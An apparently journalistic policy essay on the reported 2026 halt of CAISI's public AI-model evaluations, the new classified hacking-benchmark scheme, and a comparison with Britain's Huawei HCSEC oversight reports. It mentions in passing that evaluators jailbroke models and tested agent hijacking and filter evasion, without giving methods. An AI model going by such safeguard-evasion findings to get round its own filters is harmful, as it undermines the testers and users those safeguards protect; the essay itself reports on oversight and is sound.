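Sources told the Journal for a June 9 article that several officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had instructed CAISI to stop publishing while the government put Trump's new executive order into effect. (Hindustan Times carries the article as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.) Cairncross's post is in the White House, whereas CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department. CAISI continued testing models for the government. A White House spokeswoman told the Journal that the administration was "working closely together" and praised Cairncross, but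 did not say whether he had given the instruction.

The same sources said that the White House had also made CAISI take down its May 5 announcement of new agreements while officials finished the order. The announcement is missing from NIST's list of CAISI news as of June 4, which starts with the DeepSeek V4 Pro evaluation, though the announcement's text survives on a press-release site. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* also reports that the Commerce Department removed it without explanation. The notice was therefore taken down, but only the Journal's sources attribute the removal to the White House.

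The Journal's account suggests a struggle for control within the government. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group the work CAISI was already doing, and some saw the halt as an attempt by Cairncross and his allies to get more say over testing. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had pushed for the order alongside Cairncross, but nine days later Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported that the two were at odds. Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved, and Bessent's side thought Cairncross wasn't acting urgently enough.

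None of this suggests that the White House silenced CAISI to protect American developers. OpenAI had been urging officials to preserve the centre's power. But CAISI has tested OpenAI's models discreetly, so the company's support doesn't show that it wanted CAISI to publish more about them.

In a letter on June 26, Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, asked Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, head of the White House science office, to let CAISI continue its work and, "to the extent possible, allow its research to be published" (Budd, 2026). Budd was the only signatory, and a footnote cites the Journal's article as his source for the halt, so the letter doesn't confirm it independently. Four days later, a press release from the Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), treated the halt as fact.

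Budd valued the reports mainly because they warned American businesses about Chinese models, and both CAISI reports he cited are about DeepSeek. CAISI's other full assessment was also of a Chinese model, so the immediate effect of a complete halt would have been to stop criticism of Chinese products.

### What the June 2 order set up

The order is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days, until August 1, to set up a scheme that works as follows:

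1. The government develops a classified benchmark to measure how good AI models are at hacking.
2. The agencies set a threshold, and a model above it becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes that decision.
3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still working on is covered.
4. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners".
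5. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that they can use the model to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

The scheme is voluntary, and the order rules out using it to create a licensing requirement. The 30 days come before release to selected partners, so the public might wait considerably longer.

The order doesn't name CAISI. The agencies must consult the Commerce Department, through the director of NIST, when they design the scheme, but the order doesn't list the department among those the NSA must consult when deciding which models are covered. CAISI can still test models under its own agreements, and the Commerce Department describes its task as leading "unclassified evaluations". The NSA could therefore run the secret hacking tests while CAISI ran the rest. Transformer described CAISI as "sidelined" but noted reports that it would have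 a "crucial" role in the voluntary standards the White House was working on.

On June 5 Trump followed the order with a memorandum on AI in national security. The memorandum told the defence, energy and intelligence chiefs and the NSA to work with industry on protecting data centres and advanced AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Journal pointed out that the memorandum's section on AI threats left out CAISI.

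The order does not forbid CAISI to publish. The benchmark covers only hacking, while CAISI's reports had also dealt with cost, agent hijacking, jailbreaks and political slant. If officials did stop all model assessments, they went further than the order required.

### What classification would do to a finding

Only people with a security clearance and an official need for classified information may see it. An authorised official would have to declassify a result from the NSA's benchmark before anyone could publish it. Until then, anyone who used the result in another document would have to protect that part too, and CAISI couldn't quote the NSA's score for a model in a public report. It could run its own unclassified test and publish that score, but officials might object if the public score gave a good idea of the secret one.

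The order allows the agencies to share assessments "with AI developers and researchers as appropriate". It doesn't mention customers or the public. Budd's letter says the order lets the NSA's director decide when to share the assessments, but the only decision the order clearly gives the director is which models are covered. The order doesn't say who decides on sharing.

The White House discussed its testing framework with OpenAI and Anthropic but doesn't plan to publish the details, according to Semafor's *View*. The Journal's sources tied the reported halt to putting the order into effect, so without those details it is hard to tell when the halt should have ended. Semafor also cites a Politico report that the vetting would cover only the most advanced products of American developers. If that is right, the best American models will be vetted in secret while CAISI can still report publicly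 on Chinese ones. The public would then keep reading more about the faults of Chinese models, even if no official intended to favour American companies.

The order reduced openness about American models less than it might seem, though. The Congressional Research Service notes that NIST's earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic didn't provide for public transparency about testing either.

Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested the model days before the government's action in June forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The test apparently had little influence on the decision, which Transformer attributes to a contest between advisers and business leaders with access to the president. No CAISI report gives the result, so the customers who lost access can't judge whether the evidence justified the decision.

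### What CAISI has published since

The GLM-5.2 report is dated July 8, the day CAISI completed its assessment (CAISI, 2026). CAISI published it no earlier than July 17, nine days later and more than five weeks after the Journal's story. Officials may have spent the time between completion and publication deciding whether to allow the report's release, but ordinary editing could take as long. The joint report on Kimi K3 came out on July 23. Both reports appeared before the August 1 deadline for the new scheme, while the reported halt should still have been in force.

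The White House may have lifted the halt early, exempted Chinese models, or approved the two reports one by one. No official has said which. An exemption would fit the administration's AI Action Plan, which had asked CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese models. But an exemption and a complete lifting would have looked much the same from outside, because CAISI wasn't publishing full reports on American models anyway.

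The July reports show that the White House didn't treat every hacking score as secret. The GLM-5.2 report includes American models' scores with their filters switched off, which a security official might want to withhold. The Kimi K3 report doesn't name American models, which could be a sign of new caution but could equally have been AISI's preference.

On August 13, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with competition with China, wrote to Lutnick about a different gap. Khanna (2026) complained that CAISI no longer published findings on Chinese models' propaganda and censorship, and asked whether it would test for them in future. Neither July report has any such results. Khanna called this a "refusal" to publish, but CAISI may not have run the tests, and the Kimi K3 report was a quick study of hacking. He also asked Lutnick to justify the halt and the removal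 of the May announcement, and set a deadline of September 1.

Some material has appeared since August, including NIST's findings on GLM-5.3 and, in October, advice on AI incidents that CAISI wrote with two security agencies. According to FedScoop, Scale AI published DualChem, a chemistry test released late that month, and ran the models itself, so the test isn't a CAISI assessment of any model.

These examples show that the Associated Press's statement in November that the centre "has stopped publishing its research" was too sweeping. It is closer to the truth for detailed assessments of named models, as the last full reports CAISI is known to have published are the two from July.

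Transformer found that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that AISI discovered but none that CAISI discovered. CAISI may have found none, looked at other risks, or asked the companies to keep its results private.

### The case for secrecy

There are good security reasons to keep some results secret. In 2026 models became able to carry out long attacks on company networks by themselves. A detailed report on an unreleased model could help a foreign intelligence service decide which model to steal and see what it would be useful for. The NSA also knows about real attacks and weak points in American networks, and a benchmark built on that knowledge could reveal it. Budd, who wanted CAISI to publish, accepted that the NSA's expertise was critical and that adversaries might steal the technology.

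Reed, the Semafor columnist, argues that early knowledge of what a model can do could help the United States both attack and defend, and that any government would want to keep that advantage private. Secrecy also keeps test questions out of training data and reassures developers who hand over unreleased models. The order sets up a clearinghouse to find software flaws and coordinate their repair, and the clearinghouse could use a period of secrecy to get the most dangerous flaws fixed.

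These are strong reasons to withhold test questions, attack methods and most results on unreleased models. They are much weaker reasons to withhold an overall score for a model already on sale, especially as AISI publishes such scores and CAISI published several in July.

Secrecy also creates a security risk. The Congressional Research Service warns that attackers will have more reason to target federal systems if those systems hold a lot of sensitive information about models and cyber threats.

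The Associated Press compares AI testing with car safety, where government researchers crash cars, publish the data and use it to set standards. Reed makes a similar comparison and admits that secret testing doesn't inspire confidence, but he thinks critics overestimate how much the government has to hide, because the science of testing models is so young. The comparison is imperfect, since the details of a hacking test might help a hacker, while crash data doesn't help anyone cause a crash. But the public needs only the results of a hacking test, just as car buyers need only the results of a crash test and not the engineering details.

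### Who runs the centre

CAISI has had three heads since April 2026. The White House removed the first, a former Anthropic researcher named Collin Burns, after four days. Some officials told the Journal they thought this was because of the administration's feud with Anthropic. The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026) reports that the company had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and that Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, had declared it a "supply chain risk to national security". The NSA was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos Preview at the time.

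Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term, took over that month. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Commerce confirmed his resignation on July 20. CAISI had published its GLM-5.2 report only days before that, at the earliest. Khanna's letter says in one place that Fall resigned and in another that the White House had reportedly ousted him. Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026) quotes neither explanation from a department official, who said instead that everyone had understood from the start that the appointment was temporary. Nothing on record links his departure to the halt.

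Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting head and still held both jobs in November. A temporary head who also runs another agency is probably in a weaker position to argue with the White House about a report, though there is no public evidence that Raman has had to.

The Associated Press also reports staff departures, without giving a number. CAISI has kept some well-known specialists, including Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI. Transformer puts CAISI's funding for the year at about $15 million, which includes $10 million from Congress and the half it can spend of a $10 million government technology loan. AISI has almost six times as much money and more than three times as many staff.

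The two former officials who described the new reporting line to the Associated Press spoke anonymously to protect current staff. Critics worry that the White House might alter or tone down CAISI's findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. The former officials' account includes no example of the White House changing a finding.

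### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On September 29 Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House. According to news reports, the companies agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An auditor chosen and paid by a company usually reports to that company, so the accord could lead to more testing without making more results public. The companies' recent efforts to control what outside evaluators publish make that outcome more likely. By November the administration hadn't said how it would monitor the accord.

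Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group that works on technology, asked the Associated Press what role government testing has if companies set up their own evaluations or hire outsiders. One answer is that a government body isn't paid by the company it tests, but that matters to the public only if the government can publish its findings.

On October 4 Trump named Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force, whose job is to keep the United States dominant in AI. The Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, is also a member. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated Press that these appointments frame the safety of AI models as a national security matter needing secrecy, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Intelligence officials work in secret by default, so CAISI will probably find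 it harder to publish if it has to clear its reports with them. So far there is no public evidence that it has to.

The White House has also asked the president's council of science and technology advisers for a report on AI risks. The council has usually published its reports, so this one may become public, but it is more likely to discuss general risks than to give test results for particular American models.

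## What did Britain's Huawei evaluation centre publish, and why could it?

Years before it set up AISI, the British government had to decide how much to tell the public about tests of products made by Huawei, a Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment. The tests took place at the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire. Huawei owned HCSEC, paid for it and employed its staff. Even so, according to the law firm Skadden's *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019), one of the resulting reports was the most detailed public statement of concern by any national government about the security of Huawei's products.

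### A centre owned by the company it tested

HCSEC opened in November 2010 under an arrangement between Huawei and the government. Huawei was by then supplying BT's 21st Century Network, which the government considered critical national infrastructure. HCSEC would test the Huawei products that British phone companies used, and the government would learn more about Huawei's plans.

Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee, which oversees the intelligence agencies, examined the arrangement in *Foreign involvement in the Critical National Infrastructure* (2013). It doubted that "a self-policing arrangement" could provide, or appear to provide, the assurance needed, according to Information Age's *MPs unconvinced by Huawei’s cyber security unit, “the Cell”*. The committee wanted GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, to employ the staff. Failing that, it wanted GCHQ to oversee and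 audit the work, and the government to help choose the staff.

The government took the second option. The National Security Adviser, a senior official who reports to the prime minister, reviewed HCSEC, and the government published the executive summary of his review as *Huawei cyber security review* on December 17, 2013 (UK Government, 2013). Early in 2014 it set up an Oversight Board, as the review had recommended. HCSEC's staff continued to work for Huawei.

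The Board's chair was GCHQ's head of cyber security and, later, the head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which is part of GCHQ. A senior Huawei executive was deputy chair. Other members came from Huawei's British company, government departments, BT and Vodafone. The Board worked by consensus, but GCHQ had the final say if members couldn't agree.

### How the tests worked

HCSEC had 30 staff in 2016 and 39 at the end of 2020. They all needed the same level of security clearance as members of the intelligence services, and GCHQ or the NCSC sponsored their applications. *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2016* (2016) describes how HCSEC chose a new managing director. Huawei drafted the job description and agreed it with GCHQ, they shortlisted three candidates together, and GCHQ chaired the interview panel. The successful candidate, David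 Pollington of Microsoft, then travelled to Shenzhen for Huawei to approve his appointment. HCSEC staff had their own career structure, but their grades and salaries had to match Huawei's.

The NCSC, the phone companies and HCSEC decided together what to test, and the NCSC approved the final programme. Huawei supplied hardware and source code. The examiners tested single products and also whole networks as a particular phone company had set them up. Since 2012 they had sent each finding to the NCSC, the affected phone companies and Huawei at the same time. But if a flaw was serious enough to matter nationally, HCSEC could delay giving Huawei the full details while the British side protected itself. It did this in 2019, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020*.

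Every year the British government paid the accountants Ernst & Young to check whether HCSEC could operate independently of Huawei's headquarters. The problems they found were mostly minor. In 2020, for example, Huawei delivered six of nine hardware requests late, and a letter giving HCSEC's managing director authority over money and staff lapsed for a time in December. But the auditors' instructions excluded the larger question of whether a company should own its examiner, as well as the quality of the technical work, which GCHQ or the NCSC reviewed separately.

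### From assurance to "limited assurance"

The Board reported to the National Security Adviser each year on whether HCSEC was doing its job and keeping the risks from Huawei's equipment under control. The government published the reports.

| Published | Verdict |
|---|---|
| March 2015 | Risks "sufficiently mitigated" |
| May 2016 | Risks "sufficiently mitigated" |
| 2017 | Risks "sufficiently mitigated" |
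| July 2018 | "Only limited assurance" that this was so |
| March 2019 | Limited assurance, and "no material progress" on the faults |
| September 2020 | Limited assurance, and "limited progress" |
| June 2021 | "No overall improvement" in quality, but many specific faults repaired |

The HCSEC Oversight Board's *1st Annual Report 2015* (2015) got a friendlier reception than its wording justified. Silicon UK's article was headlined *Huawei Poses ‘No Threat’ To UK Security, Says Advisory Board*, but it quotes the Board as concluding only that HCSEC had dealt with the risks sufficiently. The report also told outsiders little about the tests. The Register (2015) complained that it didn't cover what HCSEC did or which technology and threats it investigated.

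The HCSEC Oversight Board published bad news about Huawei a year before it changed its verdict. The page for its *Huawei cyber security evaluation centre* (2017) gives the usual conclusion that the risks were "sufficiently mitigated". But according to the Board's *Annual Report 2018* (2018), the 2017 report also described two serious problems that were not apparent from that conclusion. Huawei's headquarters had been sending HCSEC only part of its source code, and Huawei couldn't build the same product twice and get the same result. The Board later wrote that these problems had limited any assurance it could give.

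In 2018 the Board concluded that it could now "provide only limited assurance" that all the risks to national security had been dealt with, and it told the National Security Adviser so. It blamed Huawei's engineering and praised HCSEC's staff, whose work had exposed the problems.

The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* (2019) was harsher, citing "serious and systematic defects in Huawei's software engineering and cyber security competence". HCSEC had reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to the phone companies in 2018, after evaluating 39 products. The NCSC considered the defects failures of basic engineering that many kinds of attacker could exploit, and did not believe that the Chinese state had caused them.

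HCSEC found significantly more flaws in 2019. The NCSC put this down to better testing and some especially bad components, and didn't think Huawei's products had got worse. A rise in the weaknesses reported in AI models may likewise show only that the testing has improved.

### The faults in Huawei's software

The examiners read source code, but a phone network runs a binary, which is source code translated into machine instructions. Testing the source code proves little unless it produces exactly the binary in the network. HCSEC therefore wanted to build each product from Huawei's source code and compare the result with the binary Huawei had shipped. The Board called a match "binary equivalence".

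Huawei's build process was too disorderly for this to work reliably. It used out-of-date tools, some of which could produce different results from the same code, on machines that had leftovers from earlier builds. By July 2018, after much effort, HCSEC and Huawei had managed a repeatable build of one product, but no British phone company could use that version. Eight builds eventually matched. The NCSC welcomed them but pointed out in 2020 that each was a special project, whereas a well-run process would produce matches routinely.

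The 2019 report also compared two versions of the software for Huawei's 4G base station, the equipment that connects mobile phones to the network. The newer version was supposed to include the company's improvements. The examiners counted copies of OpenSSL, a free program that many products use to encrypt data. Because OpenSSL handles data from strangers, a company needs to keep a single copy and update it whenever someone finds a flaw.

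| Copies of OpenSSL | Older version | Newer version |
|---|---|---|
| Full copies | 70, of 4 different versions | 6, of 2 versions |
| Partial copies | 304, of 14 versions | 17, of 3 versions |

Huawei had improved a good deal, but the newer software still seemed to contain code with ten publicly known OpenSSL flaws, some dating from 2006.

The most damaging example concerned functions that copy data within a computer's memory. The unsafe kind doesn't check that the data will fit, so an attacker who sends too much can overwrite adjacent memory and perhaps take control of the machine. Huawei's own rules required the safe kind, which has a size limit. On a public-facing part of the base station, about 11% of direct calls to one family of these functions used unsafe versions, as did 22% of direct calls to another family.

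Some of the code also hid the problem. Programmers used a function with "safe" in its name, but a separate line made the build software drop the size limit and use the unsafe function instead. A reviewer looking at the main code would see only the safe name. The Board thought that in some cases developers "may be actively working to hide bad coding practice". It did not call this sabotage, and the simpler explanation is that programmers wanted to appear to follow the rules.

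Another fault was in the operating system, the basic software on which the rest of the product runs. Many Huawei products used another company's old operating system, whose ordinary support would end in 2020, though Huawei meant to keep the products in use for longer. All its programs shared the same memory, so one flaw could expose everything. The NCSC, not Huawei, discovered the problem, and repairs in the networks took 18 months to begin. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021), Huawei and the phone companies had dealt with 52% of the affected circuit boards by the end of 2020, and a further 23% had reached the end of their supported life.

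The Board published all this while much of the faulty equipment was still in use. It described the types of flaw and gave counts and examples, but didn't explain how to attack a particular network or say which phone company had which problem. AISI did much the same when it reported how long it took to jailbreak GPT-5.5 but didn't reveal the method.

### Huawei's repair plan

Huawei didn't always accept private criticism. In 2016 HCSEC wrote a report on many of the problems with the build process, and Huawei rejected the report. In its 2019 report, the Board confirmed most of the findings and described them as systemic.

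In June 2018 the Board met at Huawei's offices in Shanghai, and NCSC engineers stayed for an extra day. Huawei presented its process for managing outside components. The NCSC then chose one, OpenSSL, and had queries run on Huawei's live development database. The results showed that Huawei allowed its products to use an unmanageable number of OpenSSL versions, including some with known flaws, which an official description of the process would not have revealed.

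That September the Board asked for a plan to repair one product, the 4G base station. In October Huawei delivered a document that mostly described how its processes were meant to work. The NCSC and the phone companies found it unacceptable and gave Huawei another four weeks, but saw no substantive progress. Huawei then accepted the criticism and promised to spend $2 billion over five years on improving engineering across the company. The Board welcomed the money but called it an initial budget for activities that Huawei hadn't yet specified.

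It was still sceptical in 2020. Examiners had found critical flaws in Huawei's fixed access products, which connect homes and offices to the network, and the 2020 report mentions significant vulnerabilities in a product that had already been through the improvement programme. Huawei introduced another major flaw while repairing the fixed access products, and the NCSC required it to rewrite the code. By June 2021 Huawei had fixed the remaining flaws and rewritten some of the code. It had also repaired, to the NCSC's satisfaction, every vulnerability that HCSEC reported in 2020. But the examiners kept finding new signs of the underlying weakness, and Huawei was much slower to change the habits that caused the faults than to repair the faults themselves.

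Huawei rejected HCSEC's private findings in 2016 but accepted similar ones after the critical report published in July 2018. Publicity may have helped, but the NCSC had also written to Huawei that without a credible plan there could be no long-term confidence in its technology, a warning that put its sales at risk. The reports don't show which pressure mattered more.

### The decision of July 2020

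By January 2020 the government had two critical reports from the Board, but it didn't ban Huawei. On January 28 it announced measures for suppliers that posed a heightened risk. A phone company could use such a supplier only under a plan the NCSC had designed for that supplier, and the plan for Huawei included HCSEC's continued work.

Less than six months later, on July 14, the government announced that Huawei would be removed from Britain's 5G networks by 2027. American policy had changed in between. The United States had already put Huawei on its Entity List of organisations subject to trade restrictions in May 2019. In May 2020 it tightened its rules on goods made abroad with American technology, which threatened Huawei's supply of components. The NCSC advised phone companies to stop buying certain products because it feared that the change would leave it and HCSEC unable to give enough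 assurance about them.

HCSEC's findings help to explain why the American rules mattered so much. In the 2019 report, the NCSC said it could give even limited assurance only because it understood the defects in Huawei's existing equipment fairly well. In late 2019 HCSEC began to examine products in which Huawei had replaced American parts, and it expected to need much more work on the hardware to reach the same level of confidence. Because of the engineering faults, Britain could tolerate Huawei's equipment only if it knew that equipment in detail, and the sanctions made much of that knowledge out of date. The findings alone had not led to a ban, and the Board said it had no input into the 2020 decisions.

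The sanctions also made it harder for HCSEC to get some testing tools and equipment, because it was part of Huawei's British company, which was on the American list too. On November 1, 2020, with the agreement of Huawei and the NCSC, it moved into a new company, Cyber Security Evaluations Limited, which Huawei still owned indirectly but which wasn't on the list. AISI also depended on technology that Washington could restrict, and in 2026 American decisions interrupted access to Anthropic's models.

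According to the 2021 report, HCSEC was still working, but its workload was shrinking. It completed 24 product tests and five network tests in 2020, despite the pandemic, compared with 42 product tests and four network tests in 2019. The Board expected phone companies to submit significantly fewer new products. Huawei confirmed that HCSEC would continue in the same form for 2021, and the NCSC still considered it essential for as long as Huawei equipment remained in British networks. The government was preparing a telecommunications security law that would set requirements for every supplier's equipment and create special powers over suppliers such as Huawei.

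### What made it possible to publish

The Board could criticise Huawei because Huawei stood to lose more than Britain did if it stopped cooperating. The phone companies could buy from someone else, and the government could tell them to. If Huawei had withdrawn its source code in protest at the 2018 report, it would have risked its sales. Instead it kept paying for HCSEC and fixed more of the faults.

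AISI and CAISI have less leverage than the Huawei centre. If OpenAI withholds an unreleased model from AISI, OpenAI can still sell the finished product in Britain, and the British government loses the chance to examine the model before release.

| | HCSEC | AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Huawei | British government | American government |
| What a company risks by refusing access | British sales | Little beyond goodwill | Little beyond goodwill |
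| Who gets the findings | Government, phone companies and Huawei together | Government and developer, and sometimes the public | Government and developer, and sometimes the public |
| Regular public report on a named company | Yes, from 2015 | No | No |

The first row shows that who pays for a test matters less than one might expect. Huawei paid for the harshest of these tests, while CAISI, which takes no fee from the companies it tests, has published no full report on an American model since 2024. Huawei's funding could still have done harm, because the company agreed HCSEC's budget every year and a smaller one would have meant fewer tests. The government protected HCSEC with controls that AI companies' paid evaluators mostly lack: an official in the chair, a publicly funded annual audit, and a programme that the NCSC approved.

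Britain's power over Huawei had limits, though. Huawei equipment was already all over British networks, and replacing it would be slow and expensive. The government also had money at stake, since Huawei had promised in 2013 to invest £1.3 billion in the British economy, which the Board mentioned in the opening paragraph of its 2016 report. The phone companies didn't always use the power they had. One put a Huawei text-messaging system into service despite problems with its evaluation, expecting to move to a version that HCSEC could test, but a year later it still hadn't.

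Even here, "a contractual matter" limited which products the NCSC could choose to test in 2020. The Board didn't explain the matter further, but it publicly objected and insisted that no contract should limit that choice. AISI and CAISI may face similar limits, but no outside board reports on them.

The Board's terms of reference required an annual report to the National Security Adviser, who would give copies to ministers on the National Security Council and a summary to the chair of the Intelligence and Security Committee. The Adviser decided who else could see it. Publication was therefore a choice the government made each year, and by 2018 it would have been awkward to stop just as the verdict turned bad. The amount of technical detail was also a choice, and the Board wrote in 2018 that it meant to give such detail only from time to time, when a problem called for it. Even so, when a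 written verdict is due on a fixed date, people notice if it doesn't appear. This is one reason some people want a similar duty for AI testers (the next section covers their proposals).

The terms also required members to keep what they learned confidential, but this didn't override the duty to report. If Huawei objected that something was commercially sensitive, the Board would take the objection into account only as far as it could still report properly on the risks, so Huawei had no veto over the text. Whether AI developers have a stronger right than this depends on contracts that the public can't see.

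HCSEC also told phone companies about flaws at the same time as it told Huawei. Users of ChatGPT Agent learned of its flaws from OpenAI, two months after the repair. An AI institute couldn't simply copy HCSEC, which served a handful of phone companies with their own security teams. OpenAI has customers everywhere, so warning them all would mean warning the public. But AISI could tell a smaller group, such as banks and government departments that use a model for sensitive work.

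HCSEC's record is strong on the five questions from the first section, except on speed. The Board named the company, gave numbers and published adverse findings in its own words, although Huawei's members had to agree to the findings or be overruled. But its September 2020 report covered tests that had started in January 2019. AI companies replace their models every few months, so a report that late would mostly cover models that few people still used.

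### Would Britain have said the same about a British company?

Huawei was a foreign company, and other governments were also treating it harshly. By 2013 a committee of the US House of Representatives had published what Mobile World Live called a "scathing assessment" of Huawei and another Chinese company, ZTE, and Australia had shut Huawei out of its national broadband network. Criticism of Huawei was unlikely to upset Britain's closest allies, and Skadden noted that the 2019 report supported concerns American officials had already raised. The HCSEC case therefore fits the theory that states are frank about foreigners at least as well as it fits the theory that frankness depends on bargaining power.

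But Huawei was just as foreign in 2015, when the Board was satisfied, as in 2018. The Board attributed its change of verdict to specific discoveries, such as the missing source code and the builds that didn't match. Attitudes to China may have made it easier to be blunt, but the Board didn't use the findings as a general argument against Chinese technology. It ruled out state interference as the cause, credited Huawei with repairs, and said that the findings might not apply even to Huawei's other products. Commerce Secretary Lutnick, by contrast, concluded from tests of three DeepSeek models that relying on foreign AI was dangerous.

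The Board's reports can't show how Britain would have treated its own industry, because the Board dealt only with Huawei. They also don't show whether Huawei was worse than its competitors, because from 2018 the Board measured it against good industry practice, not against other suppliers' equipment. The NCSC expected the new law to improve the security of every supplier's equipment, which suggests it saw weaknesses in the others too.

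A better test would be a government body that published equally frank findings about a company from its own country. One example is the joint report of November 2024 on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in which the American institute helped to expose an American company's weak safeguards. The American government's crash tests are a more lasting example. They cover both American and foreign cars, and the testers don't need a manufacturer's permission because they can buy the cars.

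A government can therefore be frank about its own country's companies, at least in some fields. The HCSEC case shows that it can also be frank about a company whose cooperation it needs, provided that the company needs the government's approval more. CAISI doesn't have that advantage over OpenAI or Anthropic, and it has instructions to promote their success. AISI has no such instructions for American companies, but it also has little power over them, so its reports on Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra are more surprising than anything the Oversight Board wrote about Huawei.

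## What must the institutes tell legislators and the public?

The law requires very little of the institutes. HCSEC's Oversight Board had to give the National Security Adviser a written verdict every year, but neither AISI nor CAISI has a comparable duty. AISI is part of the Cabinet Office and has no statute of its own. CAISI began as an executive decision of the Biden administration. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* noted that it still lacked formal authorization from Congress in June 2026. Ministers and officials therefore decide what each institute publishes, and can change that decision without asking the legislature.

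The general rules for government offices still apply. Ministers answer questions in Parliament, committees of Congress can demand documents, and anyone can make a freedom-of-information request. But these methods work best for people who already know what to ask about, and neither institute publishes a full list of the models it has tested.

### How Parliament finds out

In his February 2025 letter about AISI's new name, Kyle promised to "continue to update both Houses" on the institute's work. He didn't say when the updates would come or what they would contain, and he left the department that September. Ministers answering written questions have declined to give a "running commentary" on which models AISI tests.

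Committees can ask for more, but they depend on the institute's cooperation. In July 2026 the Commons Business and Trade Committee asked to meet AISI for its inquiry into AI and the workforce. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, the committee's chair, Byrne (2026), complained to AISI's director on September 7 that AISI had not confirmed the meeting after almost two months. AISI had then offered a date in the party conference recess, when MPs would be away. "This is not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament," he wrote. The delay may have been due to poor administration rather than reluctance, but it would have mattered less if AISI had a legal duty to report.

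MPs learned from a newspaper that Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 without letting AISI test it first. When the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, raised the report at Prime Minister's Questions, Burnham replied that AI posed risks to national security and could also help to reduce them, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI 'risks'*. The Cabinet Office said AISI was still working closely with Anthropic. The institute addressed the matter in a letter published that month, which The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* quotes. In May 2024 the Commons science committee had asked the next government to name any developer that didn't submit its models for testing before release, according to Wired-Gov, but ministers didn't adopt that rule.

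AISI can inform Parliament quickly when a minister wants it to. On November 30, 2026, Burnham read parts of a letter from the institute to the Liaison Committee, which is made up of committee chairs. AISI was "highly uncertain" but believed that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them (LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause 'significant harm' without new rules*). He had asked AISI to publish the letter that afternoon, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. AISI had sent it to him only that weekend. However, the passages he read were about the direction of the whole industry and would not help an MP who wanted to know how a particular company's safeguards had performed.

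### What an information request could get

As part of a government department, AISI comes under Britain's Freedom of Information Act 2000. Four exemptions could stand in the way of a request for its test results:

- Section 23 covers information from or about the security bodies, including GCHQ.
- Section 24 covers national security.
- Section 41 covers information that someone gave the department in confidence.
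- Section 43 covers trade secrets and commercial interests.

Under sections 24 and 43, officials have to weigh the public interest in disclosure against the harm it could do. Section 41 is the obvious exemption for a developer's documents, but it fits AISI's own measurements less well, because nobody gave those to the department. AISI would probably have to argue that publishing the score would damage the company's business or help an attacker, and the requester could ask the Information Commissioner to overrule AISI.

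The American law is similar. Its fourth exemption covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information "obtained from a person". This clearly protects a description of OpenAI's filters that OpenAI has supplied, but it is less clear whether it protects the rate at which CAISI's testers got past those filters. Officials could cite other grounds. The first exemption, for classified information, would cover results from the NSA's secret benchmark.

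In both countries, a requester would have a better case for obtaining an institute's scores than a company's documents. A request can still take months, and even a successful one would usually yield only a few files about a single test.

### The British bill that hasn't appeared

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" (quoted in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation*, 2025). In January 2025 the government said it would soon consult on the legislation and put AISI on a statutory footing, according to Society for Computers & Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025). The new footing was meant to strengthen AISI's voluntary work with developers, so it might not have given AISI power to demand a model.

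The promise faded over the next 18 months. In July 2025 an MP asked whether the government planned to give the AI Security Institute statutory powers. Feryal Clark, a junior minister, replied that expert regulators were best placed to regulate most AI systems at the point of use. City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK's broken AI policy* reported that by that September the government hadn't even published a consultation. In a Lords debate on July 16, 2026, a minister answered a question about AI legislation by mentioning a "regulation for growth Bill" and AISI's work.

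The British government's AI update of September 7, 2026 listed no frontier AI bill. The next day the Labour MP Alex Sobel presented a bill to ban the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at most tasks. The government wouldn't support it but was "exploring" narrower measures on national security, according to *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026).

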